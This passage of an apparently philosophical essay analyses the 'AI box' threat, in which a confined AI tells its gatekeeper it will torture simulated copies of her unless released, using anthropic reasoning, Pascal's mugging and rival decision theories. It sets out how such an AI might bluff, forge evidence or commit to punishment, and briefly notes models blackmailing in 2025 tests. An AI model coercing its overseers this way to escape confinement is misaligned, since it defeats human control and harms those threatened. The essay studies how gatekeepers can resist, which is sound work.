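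A copy could suffer only if it were conscious. Functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, would expect an accurate emulation of the gatekeeper to be conscious. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, arguing that simulating a mind does not create one, just as simulating a storm does not make anyone wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, also think that an ordinary computer could simulate a brain without feeling anything.

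Brain research has not settled whether such copies would be conscious. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, whose author expects to see a human brain running on a computer within a few decades, accepts that nobody yet understands how the firing of neurons is related to consciousness. In September 2026, enthusiasts connected a newer map of a fly's brain to video games, and one Reddit user suggested that they were torturing the fly and building Roko's basilisk. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. That reply is reasonable for demonstrations that mostly don't run all the way from sensation to movement, but it would be harder to make about a detailed emulation of a person.

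If simulated people feel nothing, the gatekeeper can be sure that she is not one, because she feels something. A simulation of her could make the same argument and be wrong, but the mistake would hurt nobody. Trusting her memories is riskier, because a conscious copy who trusted hers would refuse to release the AI and suffer for it. But the gatekeeper can't be certain that simulated people feel nothing, so the argument lowers *p* without bringing it to zero.

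Each of these doubts reduces *p* further. Suppose she gives the AI a 0.1 chance of having enough computing power. If it does, she gives a 0.1 chance that it knows enough about her, then a 0.5 chance that the copies would be conscious, and then a 0.2 chance that it has made them. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 0.001. Even this seems much too high for any AI that exists in 2026, since nobody has yet emulated a mouse's brain.

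### Two ways to count the copies

A *p* of 0.001 does not settle how likely the gatekeeper is to be a copy. She might begin by dividing her credence between two possible worlds. In one of them, which gets 0.999, the AI is bluffing and she is the only person in her position. The other gets 0.001 and contains *N* copies as well as the original. She then divides that 0.001 equally among the *N* + 1 people in it. Her credence in being a copy is

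*pN* / (*N* + 1),

which can never be higher than *p*.

Alternatively, she might give each world more weight the more people it contains in her position. The world without copies has a weight of (1 − *p*) × 1, and the world with copies has a weight of *p* × (*N* + 1). These add up to *pN* + 1, of which the copies account for *pN*. Her credence in being a copy is then

*pN* / (*pN* + 1),

which gets closer and closer to 1 as *N* grows.

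| Number of copies (*N*) | Credence in being a copy, with *p* held fixed | Credence in being a copy, with worlds weighted by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Suppose the torture would do her 10,000 units of harm, and the chance that the AI would carry it out is 0.1. With a million copies, her expected harm from refusing would be about 1 unit on the first method and 999 on the second.

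Elga's indifference principle doesn't settle which method is right, because it only compares people within the same world, and both methods treat those people equally. To choose, the gatekeeper needs a further assumption about what she can learn from her own existence. The two main candidates, both named by Bostrom, are the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random member of some class of observers in whichever world is real. Under the self-indication assumption, she treats her existence as evidence for worlds with more observers.

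Self-indication leads to the second formula. Self-sampling leads to the first only if the class is limited to people in her exact position. Suppose the class also includes the eight billion or so people alive today. Only one member of the class is having this conversation if there are no copies, compared with about a million if there are. Finding herself in the conversation is then nearly a million times more likely if the copies exist, so self-sampling also gives about 0.999. A defender of the first formula therefore has to explain why the class should leave out everyone else, and philosophers have not agreed on a rule for this.

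A simple argument supports the second formula. If 1,000 gatekeepers receive this threat and one of the AIs is telling the truth, with a million copies, then 99.9% of the 1,001,000 people who read the message are copies. This is persuasive if the gatekeeper's only doubt is whether her particular AI is bluffing. But she may also doubt that any computer could produce a conscious person. If none can, there are no copies in any of the 1,000 laboratories.

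Bostrom's best-known objection to self-indication is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to find out which is true, but the philosopher says they don't need to, because their own existence already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely. Most people find this absurd. The gatekeeper would be making a similar inference if she became almost certain that she was a copy just because the AI claimed to have a million copies of her. Yet rejecting self-indication also has strange consequences, and neither assumption is clearly right.

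### Pascal's mugging

Under the second formula, the AI can overcome any fixed amount of doubt by claiming to have more copies. If the gatekeeper thought the claim was a thousand times less likely, the AI could claim a thousand times as many copies and leave *pN* unchanged.

In 2007 Yudkowsky described the same difficulty in a problem he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars, and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. Even if you give his claim only a tiny probability, the expected number of deaths is enormous if the number of victims is large enough. Someone who compares acts by their expected utility therefore seems to have to pay.

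The problem is worst for a gatekeeper who pities the copies, since one who fears only for herself has at most one person's torture to consider. If the AI threatens to create and torture *N* copies unless she releases it, the expected harm of refusing is *p* × *d* × *N* × *T*, where *T* is the harm of torturing one copy. With *p* at 0.001, *d* at 0.1, *T* at 1 unit and a million copies, this comes to 100 units. If the loss from release is 1,000 units, she should refuse. But if the AI claims a hundred million copies and she doubts it no more than before, the expected harm is 10,000 units and she should give in.

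This calculation assumes that a freed AI would torture nobody. An AI with access to all the world's computers could run far more copies than it could in confinement, so even a small chance that it would torture people after its release could outweigh everything she hoped to prevent.

### Doubting large claims more

She could also let *p* fall as *N* rises. If claiming ten times as many copies made the AI ten times less believable, *pN* would stay the same and the AI would gain nothing by exaggerating.

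Hardware limits how many copies an AI can run at once, so an AI on a small server that claims to be running a million is almost certainly lying. Well below that limit, though, a larger number is hardly less believable than a smaller one, because an AI that can run one copy can make a second by duplicating a file.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more general reason. If one person decides the fate of a million others, almost everybody is one of the million, so you are very unlikely to be the one who decides.

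This works well if the copies already exist and share the gatekeeper's experience. Suppose the AI will torture all of them if the original refuses. Under the second formula, her credence that the copies exist *and* that she is the original is *p* / (*pN* + 1), or about one in a million. Multiplied by a million copies, this gives an expected number of about one whose fate depends on her. That number can't exceed one, however large *N* is, and under the first formula it can't exceed *p*. Adding copies makes it less likely that she is the original, whose choice determines what happens to them. This calculation counts only the effects of her own act, and some of the decision theories in the next section count more.

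Hanson's reasoning is less convincing if the AI says it will make the copies later. They would not share her present experience, so she has no reason to think she is one of them. To apply his argument, she would have to suppose that she could just as easily have been any of these future people, which is much more debatable.

### Putting a limit on utility

Some philosophers and economists avoid Pascal's mugging by saying that utility is bounded, so that no outcome can be worse than a fixed limit. If that limit were 10,000 units and *p* × *d* were 0.0001, a threat to the copies could add at most 1 unit to the expected harm of refusing.

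The limit would also apply to the harm from releasing the AI, but this need not matter. If the harms from release and from mass torture both reached the limit, the gatekeeper would only have to judge whether releasing the AI or refusing was more likely to lead to disaster. An AI that threatens to torture millions of people is surely more likely to do terrible things once free than to be telling the truth about the copies.

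The drawback of this reply is that another million victims hardly count near the limit. Many people think that torturing two million people is about twice as bad as torturing one million, whatever else has happened. The limit also doesn't help a gatekeeper who is afraid for herself. The badness of one person's torture was already bounded, and limiting it doesn't reduce the 0.999 that the second formula gives her.

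### Rivals who would reward refusal

One reader of Armstrong's 2010 post proposed countering the AI's copies with "defensive simulations". The gatekeeper would resolve that if she ever helped to build a friendly superintelligence, she would ask it to use a large part of a galaxy to simulate people in exactly her present situation. Those who refused to release the AI would get a surprise party, followed by a blissful life. The gatekeeper could then think that if she was a copy, she was probably one of these simulations rather than one of the AI's.

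This extends the brain race of the previous section into the future, when computers may be far larger but there is also more doubt about whether the copies will be made. Let *r* be her credence that the defenders will make their *M* copies. Under the second formula, her credence that she is one of the AI's copies becomes *pN* / (*pN* + *rM* + 1). If *p* is 0.001 and *N* is a million, *pN* is 1,000. If *r* is only one in a million but *M* is a trillion, *rM* is a million, and her credence that she is one of the AI's copies falls from 0.999 to about 0.001.

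But the AI can make the same move by saying that, after it escapes by some other route, it will use ten galaxies to torture people who refused. The defenders would also face the same difficulties as the AI. They would have to reconstruct what the gatekeeper experienced today, and once they had their superintelligence, they would gain nothing by spending part of a galaxy on keeping the promise. A gatekeeper who thinks extreme suffering matters far more than happiness would also take little comfort from a good chance of a party.

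She could instead imagine, as critics of Roko's basilisk do, a rival simulator that would torture her for giving in. The AI's message makes its own threat somewhat more credible than the rival's, because the rival has sent no message. But if the message barely raises her credence that she will be tortured for refusing, even a weak reason to expect the opposite would cancel it. For example, a developer might well run simulated gatekeepers to find out which of them can resist a threat, and wouldn't want to reward the ones who gave in.

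Under the first formula, nobody needs defensive simulations, because the AI's copies never add more than *p* to her risk. Under the second, her safety depends on enormous numbers that both sides have made up.

### What the AI could show her

The AI might try to prove its claim by opening a second window in which a copy of the gatekeeper begs for mercy, but a language model could write the pleas without anyone suffering. The AI could also show her a list, dated yesterday, of everything she has typed today, though the list could be a forgery or a good prediction. It could show her the program that runs the copies, but she would be unlikely to understand it, and nobody knows how to tell from a program whether it is conscious.

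Better evidence would have to come from outside, for example from engineers who compared the computer's workload and electricity use with the tasks they had given it. If they found enough unexplained activity to run a human brain, *p* should rise. If the machine was idle, they could conclude that no copies were running on it at the time. But their report could not prove to the gatekeeper that she was the original, because a copy would also read a report, one written by the AI.

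Looking at the AI's evidence could leave her worse off, since it is useful to her only if it could change what she does. If she would refuse even with *p* at 1, looking will only distress her. If she would give in at some value of *p*, the AI has every reason to choose evidence that will push her past that value. She might discount whatever she sees, but the AI may be better at deceiving her than she is at judging how much to discount.

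Agreeing to look at proof could also lead the AI to create the copies. As long as the gatekeeper cannot tell a true claim from a bluff, real copies persuade her no more than imaginary ones, and they take computing power that the AI could use for something else. An AI whose only goal is to get out will therefore bluff, which is a further reason to keep *p* low. If she lets the AI know that proof would sway her, it has a reason to make copies that it can prove are real. She can remove that reason by refusing to look. Gatekeepers can respond in much the same way when an AI claims to have bound itself to punish them.

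The developers, however, can inspect the machine without bargaining with the AI. If there is a real chance that the machine is running conscious people, the developers have reason to find out for those people's sake, and they can stop the program without releasing the AI.

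## What decision theories tell a threatened gatekeeper

Suppose the gatekeeper is sure that the AI has made copies of her and will torture every copy that refuses to release it. She still has to decide whether to release it. Decision theorists agree that she should compare what would happen if she gave in with what would happen if she refused, but they disagree about what she should hold fixed when she makes the comparison. The same disagreement arises in ordinary blackmail, which involves no copies.

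### A blackmailer who threatens only people who pay

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer who has a secret that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish the secret, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer predicts perfectly and does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim receives a letter saying that the program is running.

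Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The victim can't change the fact that the program is running. Paying will cost her $1,000 and refusing $1,000,000, so CDT recommends paying.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Now that the letter has come, learning that she will pay would mean a loss of $1,000, while learning that she will refuse would mean a loss of $1,000,000, so EDT also recommends paying.

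Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, though neither affects the other. When the victim imagines refusing, she should therefore imagine that the blackmailer had predicted a refusal and never started the program. In this comparison, she loses $1,000 if she pays and nothing if she refuses, so under FDT she should refuse, even after the letter has arrived.

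Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai outlined on LessWrong in 2009, she should follow the policy that looked best before she made her present observations. UDT therefore also recommends refusing, because before any letter arrived, a policy of refusing would have prevented the blackmail that a policy of paying would have led to. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer is close to UDT because it also compares policies rather than single acts.

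A perfect predictor would never send the letter to someone who refuses, so Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusing has an expected cost of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. Someone who always pays loses $1,000. FDT still says to refuse, even though a refuser who gets the letter knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. The two policies are equally good at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that FDT pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the victim should pay, but refusing would then cost only $110, so this is probably a slip for 0.11%.)

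### Paying for good news

CDT and EDT disagree about another letter, which also appears in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that defends FDT. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to ask her for $1,000. The letter says the predictor sent it because either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay.

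Once she has the letter, paying would prove that her house is sound and refusing would prove that it is infested, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing because her answer cannot affect whether she has termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because a different output from her decision procedure would change only whether she got the letter. People disposed to pay get it when their houses are sound and people disposed to refuse get it when their houses are infested, but both groups have termites equally often.

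The letter is not a threat by the definition used here, because the predictor will do nothing to her if she refuses. The case shows that someone can exploit a follower of EDT without being able to harm her.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put the difference between the theories into a pair of formulas. They divide the facts that matter into those the act *A* cannot influence, *K*, and those it can, *C*, and write *u* for the value of an outcome:

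- EDT: the value of *A* is Σ Pr(*K* | *A*) Σ Pr(*C* | *KA*) *u*(*KCA*)
- CDT: the value of *A* is Σ Pr(*K*) Σ Pr(*C* | *KA*) *u*(*KCA*)

In each formula, the outer sum runs over the possible *K* and the inner one over the possible *C*. The formulas differ only in their first probability. EDT uses the probability of termites given that she refuses, while CDT uses the probability of termites whatever she does. FDT uses CDT's formula but puts fewer facts in *K*, because it treats an accurate prediction of her decision as something her decision procedure influences.

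| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program that publishes a secret | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| The letter about termites | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

### The simulation threat once the AI has made it

Consider a gatekeeper who follows CDT and counts everyone's suffering equally. By Elga's indifference principle, her credence that she is a copy is *N*/(*N* + 1). If she is a copy, she can do harm only by refusing, which costs *T*. If she is the original, she can do harm only by releasing the AI, which costs *L*. Her expected losses are

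- *N*/(*N* + 1) × *T* if she refuses, and
- 1/(*N* + 1) × *L* if she releases the AI.

Both expected losses have the same denominator, so she should refuse only if *N* × *T* is less than *L*. If *T* is 1 unit and *L* is 100,000, the two losses are equal at 100,000 copies. With a million copies, the expected loss is about 1 unit if she refuses and about 0.1 if she releases the AI, so under CDT she should give in. If the AI would carry out its threat only with probability *d*, the condition for refusing becomes *d* × *N* × *T* < *L*. Doubt about whether the copies exist weakens the threat further.

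An impartial gatekeeper who follows EDT reaches the same threshold without considering whether she is the original or a copy. She takes the existence of the copies as given but treats her answer as evidence about theirs. If she refuses, they almost certainly all refuse. Refusing is therefore evidence that the AI will torture *N* copies, a loss of *N* × *T*. Releasing the AI is evidence that the original has released it, a loss of *L*. She should refuse if *N* × *T* is less than *L*.

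The two theories agree even if the copies match her imperfectly. Let *k* be how much her refusing, rather than giving in, raises the chance that any other person in her position refuses. It is 1 if they always answer alike and 0 if her answer is no evidence about theirs. Taking this evidence into account multiplies both of her expected losses by 1 + *kN*, so it doesn't change which is larger. CDT ignores the evidence, which is equivalent to setting *k* to 0.

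A selfish gatekeeper gives in to a smaller threat, because she counts only her own share of the harm from release. If her share of the 100,000 units is 100, she gives in once there are more than 100 copies, a thousandth of the number at which an impartial gatekeeper gives in. This is true whether she follows CDT or EDT, because she does not care what happens to the other copies.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, observe that Elga's threat of torture fails against a gatekeeper who cares only about the real world, even if that gatekeeper is in a simulation. Such a gatekeeper sets *T* to zero and refuses however many copies there are. Few people could be so indifferent to their own torture, but the paper notes that a developer might naturally instruct an AI to care only about real events. An AI gatekeeper with those instructions would resist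 the threat. Its copies would also refuse, and if they were conscious, they could suffer as a result.

### Comparing policies

FDT and UDT also ask whether the AI would have threatened someone with a different policy. Let *a* now be the chance that the AI threatens a gatekeeper it expects to give in, and *r* the chance that it threatens one it expects to refuse. Assume for the moment that its expectations are correct and that it would torture nobody after its release. A policy of giving in has an expected loss of *a* × *L*. A policy of refusing has an expected loss of *r* × *d* × *N* × *T*. Refusing is the better policy if

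*r* × *d* × *N* × *T* < *a* × *L*.

Suppose there are a million copies, *T* is 1 and *L* is 100,000. Suppose also that the AI always threatens people it expects to give in and always carries out its threats, so *a* and *d* are both 1.

| Chance that the AI threatens someone it expects to refuse (*r*) | Expected loss from a policy of refusing | Expected loss from a policy of giving in |
|---|---|---|
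| 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

A gatekeeper who follows CDT gives in once she receives the threat, because 1,000,000 is more than 100,000. But refusing is the better policy whenever *r* is below 0.1, and a gatekeeper who follows FDT or UDT acts on that policy even after the threat arrives.

They do not recommend that she refuse every threat. If *r* and *a* are equal, her policy does not affect whether the AI threatens her, and the condition for refusing is again *d* × *N* × *T* < *L*. A follower of FDT then gives in whenever an impartial follower of CDT would. The case for refusing depends on the AI being less willing to threaten people it expects to refuse.

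Refusing is the better policy only if the AI is also good at predicting who will refuse. Suppose it threatens every gatekeeper it expects to give in and no others, but misjudges gatekeepers of both kinds one time in eleven. A gatekeeper who refuses then has a 1/11 chance of being threatened, for an expected loss of about 91,000 units. One who gives in has a 10/11 chance of being threatened, and the expected loss is also about 91,000. If the AI made mistakes more often than that, giving in would be the better policy.

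How the AI makes its predictions matters as well as how often it is right. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the example of a predictor who goes only by eye colour. The predictor may be right 99% of the time, but someone who follows FDT knows that her reasoning played no part in the prediction, so she treats it as a fixed fact. An AI might similarly threaten every gatekeeper in her first week because new staff usually give in. A new gatekeeper's decision procedure has no influence on whether the AI threatens her, so under FDT she would take the threat as given. An AI that knows little about its gatekeeper may well predict her this way. The argument for refusing is then much weaker than against a predictor that works through her reasoning.

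### When the copies are the AI's way of predicting

An AI that can copy the gatekeeper can predict her very well by threatening the copies and seeing what they say. Suppose it does this first and threatens the original only if the copies give in. A gatekeeper who reads the threat may then be one of the copies, in which case her answer helps decide whether the AI threatens the original.

This can give even a gatekeeper who follows CDT a reason to refuse. Suppose the AI runs one trial copy of her, and she expects that the original would give in. If she is the copy, refusing will stop the AI from threatening the original. That prevents a loss of 100,000 units and exposes her to at most 1 unit of torture. If she is the original, refusing prevents the same loss directly, so she should refuse in either case.

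The reason disappears if the AI runs a million trial copies of the gatekeeper and acts on the majority's answer. A gatekeeper who expected most of them to give in would know that her own answer could not change the result, so under CDT she would again compare *N* × *T* with *L*. FDT avoids this difficulty because it treats her as choosing every copy's answer at once.

But FDT does not always recommend refusing. A policy of refusing protects the original, but the AI learns about the policy by threatening the copies. If it tortures a million of them for refusing, the policy loses 1,000,000 units, while giving in would have lost 100,000. Refusing is the better policy only if the chance that the AI tortures the copies is below 0.1.

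There is some reason to think this chance is low. The AI gets what it wants from the copies once they answer, and torturing them cannot frighten an original who never hears of the trial. It would have a reason to torture them only if it enjoyed cruelty or had bound itself to punish every refusal. It also would not need a million copies to predict one answer. If it can predict the gatekeeper's answer without making conscious copies, a policy of refusing protects her as it would against the ordinary blackmailer, and no copies suffer for it.

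### Copies that suffer whatever they answer

A reply to Armstrong's post proposed a harsher version of the threat. If the original gatekeeper refuses, the AI will create several million simulated beings, put each through a conversation like hers, and torture them all, whatever they say. The beings need not resemble her closely, so the AI would not have to scan her brain or study her for long.

A selfish gatekeeper who follows CDT would refuse, because her answer cannot save her if she is simulated and the AI cannot hurt her if she is the original. An impartial gatekeeper who follows CDT knows that her answer has effects only if she is the original. In that case, refusing will cause *N* × *T* of suffering and releasing the AI will cause a loss of *L*, so her threshold is the same as before.

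EDT can lead the selfish gatekeeper to give in. The simulated beings exist only if the original gatekeeper refused. If they all answer exactly as she does, her "yes" means that the original also said "yes" and she is safe because no simulated beings exist, while her "no" means that millions exist and she is almost certainly one of them. She would therefore release the AI because saying "yes" is evidence that she is safe, even though her answer could never save her from torture.

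If the beings are unlike her, whether her answer is evidence that she is the original depends on how she assigns credence. Suppose half of all people in this position say "yes", with no connection between their answers, and a refusal by the original leads to a million simulations. If she first divides her credence equally between the original's two possible answers, and then among the people in each world, she is two-thirds likely to be the original if she says "yes" and about two in a million likely if she says "no". But if she gives more weight to worlds with more people in her position, the chance is about two in a million whichever answer she gives, so EDT gives her no selfish reason to say "yes".

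EDT's verdict depends on a similar choice in a case that Isaacs and Levinstein devised. John's kidnappers toss a fair coin in private and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 90% chance of being green if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it, so he never knows which round he is in, but he is certain that he always makes the same choice.

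John sees a red light. If he is someone who does not pay, the light makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured, but if he is someone who pays, he can be less confident, since the light may be red only because he rigged it. EDT recommends paying a dollar to be less confident of torture, although the coin has already landed, while CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar.

Isaacs and Levinstein think the case shows that EDT is wrong, but they acknowledge that their argument relies on a disputed view of self-locating belief. Some philosophers reject that view and hold that learning about one's own place in the world should not change one's beliefs about what the world is like. If they are right, paying would not make John less confident of torture, so EDT would not tell him to pay.

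The harsher threat is more serious for FDT than John's case. If the simulated beings run the gatekeeper's decision procedure, then under FDT her answer determines whether they exist. If they reason differently, FDT treats any link between their answers and hers as a coincidence, as it does with the termites.

### How doubt about being simulated changes strategy

Kovarik and his co-authors studied what happens when players in a game cannot tell whether they are real. They began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two AI agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the game and then play it for real. Because they have seen the simulation, they know they are outside it and that nobody is watching to decide how to treat them, so they defect.

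The players can sustain cooperation if the simulated agents also watch a simulation before choosing, the agents inside that one do the same, and so on. The device has a small chance, say 1%, of not starting another simulation, which keeps the chain from going on forever. An agent that has to choose therefore has a 1% chance of being in the real world, and the chance that it is *n* levels down is 0.99ⁿ × 0.01. Only the real agents' choices affect payoffs, but an agent that defects in a simulation may lead the agents watching it to defect too. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to a repeated game with a 99% chance of another round after each one.

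A gatekeeper who meets a confined AI only once has no later meetings in which a reputation for refusing would help her. The possibility that she is in a simulation could give her a similar reason to refuse, because the AI may be watching her before it decides how to treat the original gatekeeper. Her answer would then affect the AI's decision in the ordinary causal way, so she doesn't need FDT to see the point of refusing.

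The same doubt can help an extortionist. Players in a repeated game can sustain unfair outcomes as well as cooperation, and the same is true in the game with simulations. In the paper's example, one player could defect whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten, demand that the other still cooperate, and punish any refusal by defecting from then on.

Kovarik and colleagues expect that people would normally join such a game only if it made them all better off, because joining means handing their decisions to a program that others can simulate. The gatekeeper has not agreed to this. In their game both players also watch the simulations, while a confined AI would see how she behaves and show her nothing reliable about itself. She may gain a reason to refuse, but she cannot check whether the AI responds to refusals as the argument requires.

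### The objection that refusing is insane

The best-known criticism of FDT's advice on blackmail comes from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well, but not perfectly, and you are certain you will never face such a situation again. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

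Parfit made much the same objection about the man who dies for a coconut. The objection is even more serious for a gatekeeper who believes that a million copies exist. If she refuses and the AI carries out its threat, the copies will suffer because of a policy that was meant to prevent the threat but failed.

Defenders of FDT replied in the comments under Schwarz's post. One argued in January 2019 that a perfect predictor would never blackmail a follower of FDT, and that with an imperfect predictor, FDT does better more often than it does worse. Schwarz accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average, but he thought a better test was which theory gives good results across many decision problems, however people came to face them. Someone who already faces a blackmailer does better by following CDT.

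In 2022, another commenter objected that FDT will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. The objection is correct, and it makes Schwarz's example less typical than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Schwarz answered that such a reliable blackmailer is still possible, and that FDT gives the wrong advice in that case.

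The AI does not have to be so extraordinarily reliable in the gatekeeper's case. Giving in would lose 100,000 units and the threatened harm is 1,000,000, so refusing can be the better policy even if the AI threatens almost a tenth of the people who would refuse. This makes FDT's advice easier to defend here than in the $1 case, though it would still be terrible for the copies whenever the AI made a mistake.

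A third reply, which a reader quoted to Schwarz in 2020, was that you might not be the real victim. The blackmailer has to work out what you would do if she threatened you, and you could be the hypothetical person in her calculation. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. An ordinary victim can surely say the same, but a gatekeeper who believes that the AI tests its threats on conscious copies can't, because she may be one of those copies.

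The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all "fair" problems, roughly those where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. A problem in which someone punishes people just for following FDT would not be fair, since any theory would do badly if its followers were punished for following it. Schwarz thinks this definition favours FDT. A follower of CDT can say that the blackmail problem is unfair too, because what happens to the victim depends partly on a prediction she can no longer change.

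Schwarz also thinks that FDT is incomplete. To use it, the gatekeeper must suppose that her decision procedure, a mathematical function, gives an output that it does not in fact give, which is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so FDT needs a rule for what would change and what would stay the same. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of how similar two procedures must be for a change in one to count as a change in the other. A gatekeeper who suspects that the AI has only a rough model of her therefore cannot look up how rough the model can be before FDT no longer recommends refusing.

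Schwarz himself suggests keeping CDT and changing what people care about. A victim with enough pride, who would rather be exposed than submit, will refuse to pay even if she follows CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. Pride may be enough to resist a demand for hush money, but it would have to be extraordinary to resist a threat to a million copies. With *T* at 1 and *L* at 100,000, a gatekeeper who follows CDT expects to lose about 0.9 units more by refusing than by giving in, so submitting would have to feel nearly as bad to her as the torture.

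### Whether FDT is only advice to precommit

Some readers accept FDT's calculations but deny that they show how a threatened person should choose. They take the calculations to show which commitments it would have been good to make before the threat arrived. Followers of CDT can agree. The victim of the program that publishes a secret would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to bind herself to refuse. This reading avoids the strange suggestion that a decision today can influence yesterday's prediction. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a related proposal by the philosopher Christopher Meacham, cohesive decision theory, on which people should, roughly, do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to at the beginning of their lives.

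Yudkowsky and Soares see no need to commit beforehand. Binding oneself takes foresight and can use up resources, and nobody can foresee every threat. They think that if it would be rational to commit to refusing, it is also rational to refuse without having made the commitment. They add that CDT advises its own followers to stop using it for future problems of this kind if they can, which they take as a sign that it is not the correct theory of rational choice. Some defenders of CDT accept that consequence, which fits Parfit's view of dispositions.

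The two readings give different advice to a gatekeeper who had not thought about threats before the AI made one. If FDT is only advice to precommit, it is too late for her to follow it, and CDT tells her to give in to the threat against a million copies. If FDT is a theory of rational choice, she should refuse as if she had precommitted, provided that *r* is low enough. An AI that can predict her well will decide whether to threaten her based on what she would actually do, so a gatekeeper who believes in FDT but would panic when threatened is no safer than one who follows CDT.

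## Committing in advance to refuse, and where that fails

In reply to Armstrong's 2010 post, Yudkowsky wrote that he would never find himself in the situation it described, because he always presses the reset button in such situations. His point was that an AI able to simulate him would predict that a threat would lead to a reset, so it would have no reason to make one. The argument doesn't depend on resetting the AI before it tortures anyone, which it might already have done.

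A refusal policy is a standing disposition never to comply with threats, whatever compliance would save in the case at hand. Yudkowsky's version adds a penalty for the AI. It keeps the gatekeeper from being threatened only under certain conditions:

- The AI can predict how she will respond to a threat.
- She really will respond that way, even when she is frightened.
- The AI makes threats only when it expects to gain from them.

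### Why a reset deters more than a refusal

Suppose an AI values freedom at 100 units and has a 0.1 chance of eventually winning its release if it behaves well. Waiting is then worth 10 units to it. If the gatekeeper refuses a threat and carries on as before, the AI loses nothing when the threat fails, so it gains by trying even if there is only one chance in a thousand that she will give in. If she erases the AI after refusing, it loses those 10 units. Threatening her is then better than waiting only if the chance that she gives in is above 0.1.

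The threat of a reset deters an AI only if the reset would destroy something the AI cares about. Pressing the button may just start the same program again, and an AI that cares only about what later runs achieve would lose little. An AI that expects to be deleted anyway has nothing to lose, and the models in the 2025 blackmail tests were in roughly that position. A developer who relies on erasure as a deterrent therefore has a reason to leave a well-behaved AI some prospect it values.

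By the definition used here, a gatekeeper's vow to erase the AI if it makes threats can itself be a threat, and the AI could respond with its own refusal policy. But a gatekeeper who learns that her AI is hostile will usually want to erase it anyway. Her vow is then a warning, and it is credible under backward induction because she would have a reason to carry it out. It is less credible if the AI cost a billion dollars to train and her employer would rather keep and study it.

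### Commitment races

The AI might try to commit first to threatening every gatekeeper and punishing every refusal, even when it predicts that the threat will fail.

| | She has not committed to refusing | She has committed to refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI has not committed to punishing** | She can ignore a threat if the AI would lose by carrying it out | The AI has no reason to threaten her |
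| **The AI has committed to punishing** | She gives in if she fears the punishment more than the release | She refuses, and the AI punishes her |

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts will compete to make such commitments as early as possible. These agents ignore history, including whether somebody created their present options out of malice. He called them both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, but give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit first, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window.

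An agent counts as committing first if it has not yet learned of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. Two agents that commit without knowing of each other's commitments can commit themselves to a disastrous outcome. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. The first AI counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the second draws the line at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are mathematical rules for dividing a gain fairly, and they can give different answers. Many years later the AIs meet and end up in all-out war.

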